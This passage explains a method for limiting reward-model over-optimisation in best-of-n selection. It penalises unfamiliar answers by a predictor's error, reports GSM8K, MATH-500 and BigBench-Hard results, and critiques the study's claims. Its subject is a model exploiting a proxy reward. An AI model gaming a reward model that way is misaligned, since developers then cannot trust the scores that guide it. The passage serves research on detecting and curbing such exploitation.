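Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, leave the policy alone and lower the score of unfamiliar answers in best-of-n selection. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it learned from, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

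cautious score = proxy reward − weight × prediction error

In the three-answer example, C scores 1 point higher than B, so best-of-n stops choosing C once C's penalty is more than 1 point larger than B's. Training the predictor requires only prompts and answers sampled from the policy, not true labels. Behaviour-supported regularization, which beat a capped proxy in the Alpaca-7B experiment, applies a similar idea during training.

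The team used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and sampled up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), but also tested it on harder mathematics and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell shows peak accuracy, then accuracy at 512 answers, in percent.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
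| Proxy reward | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K rises steadily with the number of answers, but in their figures it falls 1.5 points from its peak. That is still far less than the 7.7 points lost with the proxy alone. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best, which is as much evidence about that reward model as about caution. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In the example they analyse, the penalised answer was wrong, but it also lacked the required format, which familiar answers usually have.

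The penalty weight still has to be chosen. On GSM8K, weights of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best, but finding this range required an answer key. A more accurate predictor was not better, because it also predicted unfamiliar answers well and so stopped flagging them.

A developer can treat the cautious score as a new proxy, use fresh labels to find its proxy point, and then cap it. The penalty for unusual answers discourages rare exploits, and the cap limits the damage from exploits that look familiar. If the reference policy already gave C 29% of the time, C would look ordinary and the penalty would not discourage it. The penalty also lowers the scores of good but unusual answers, and the cap does not correct this.
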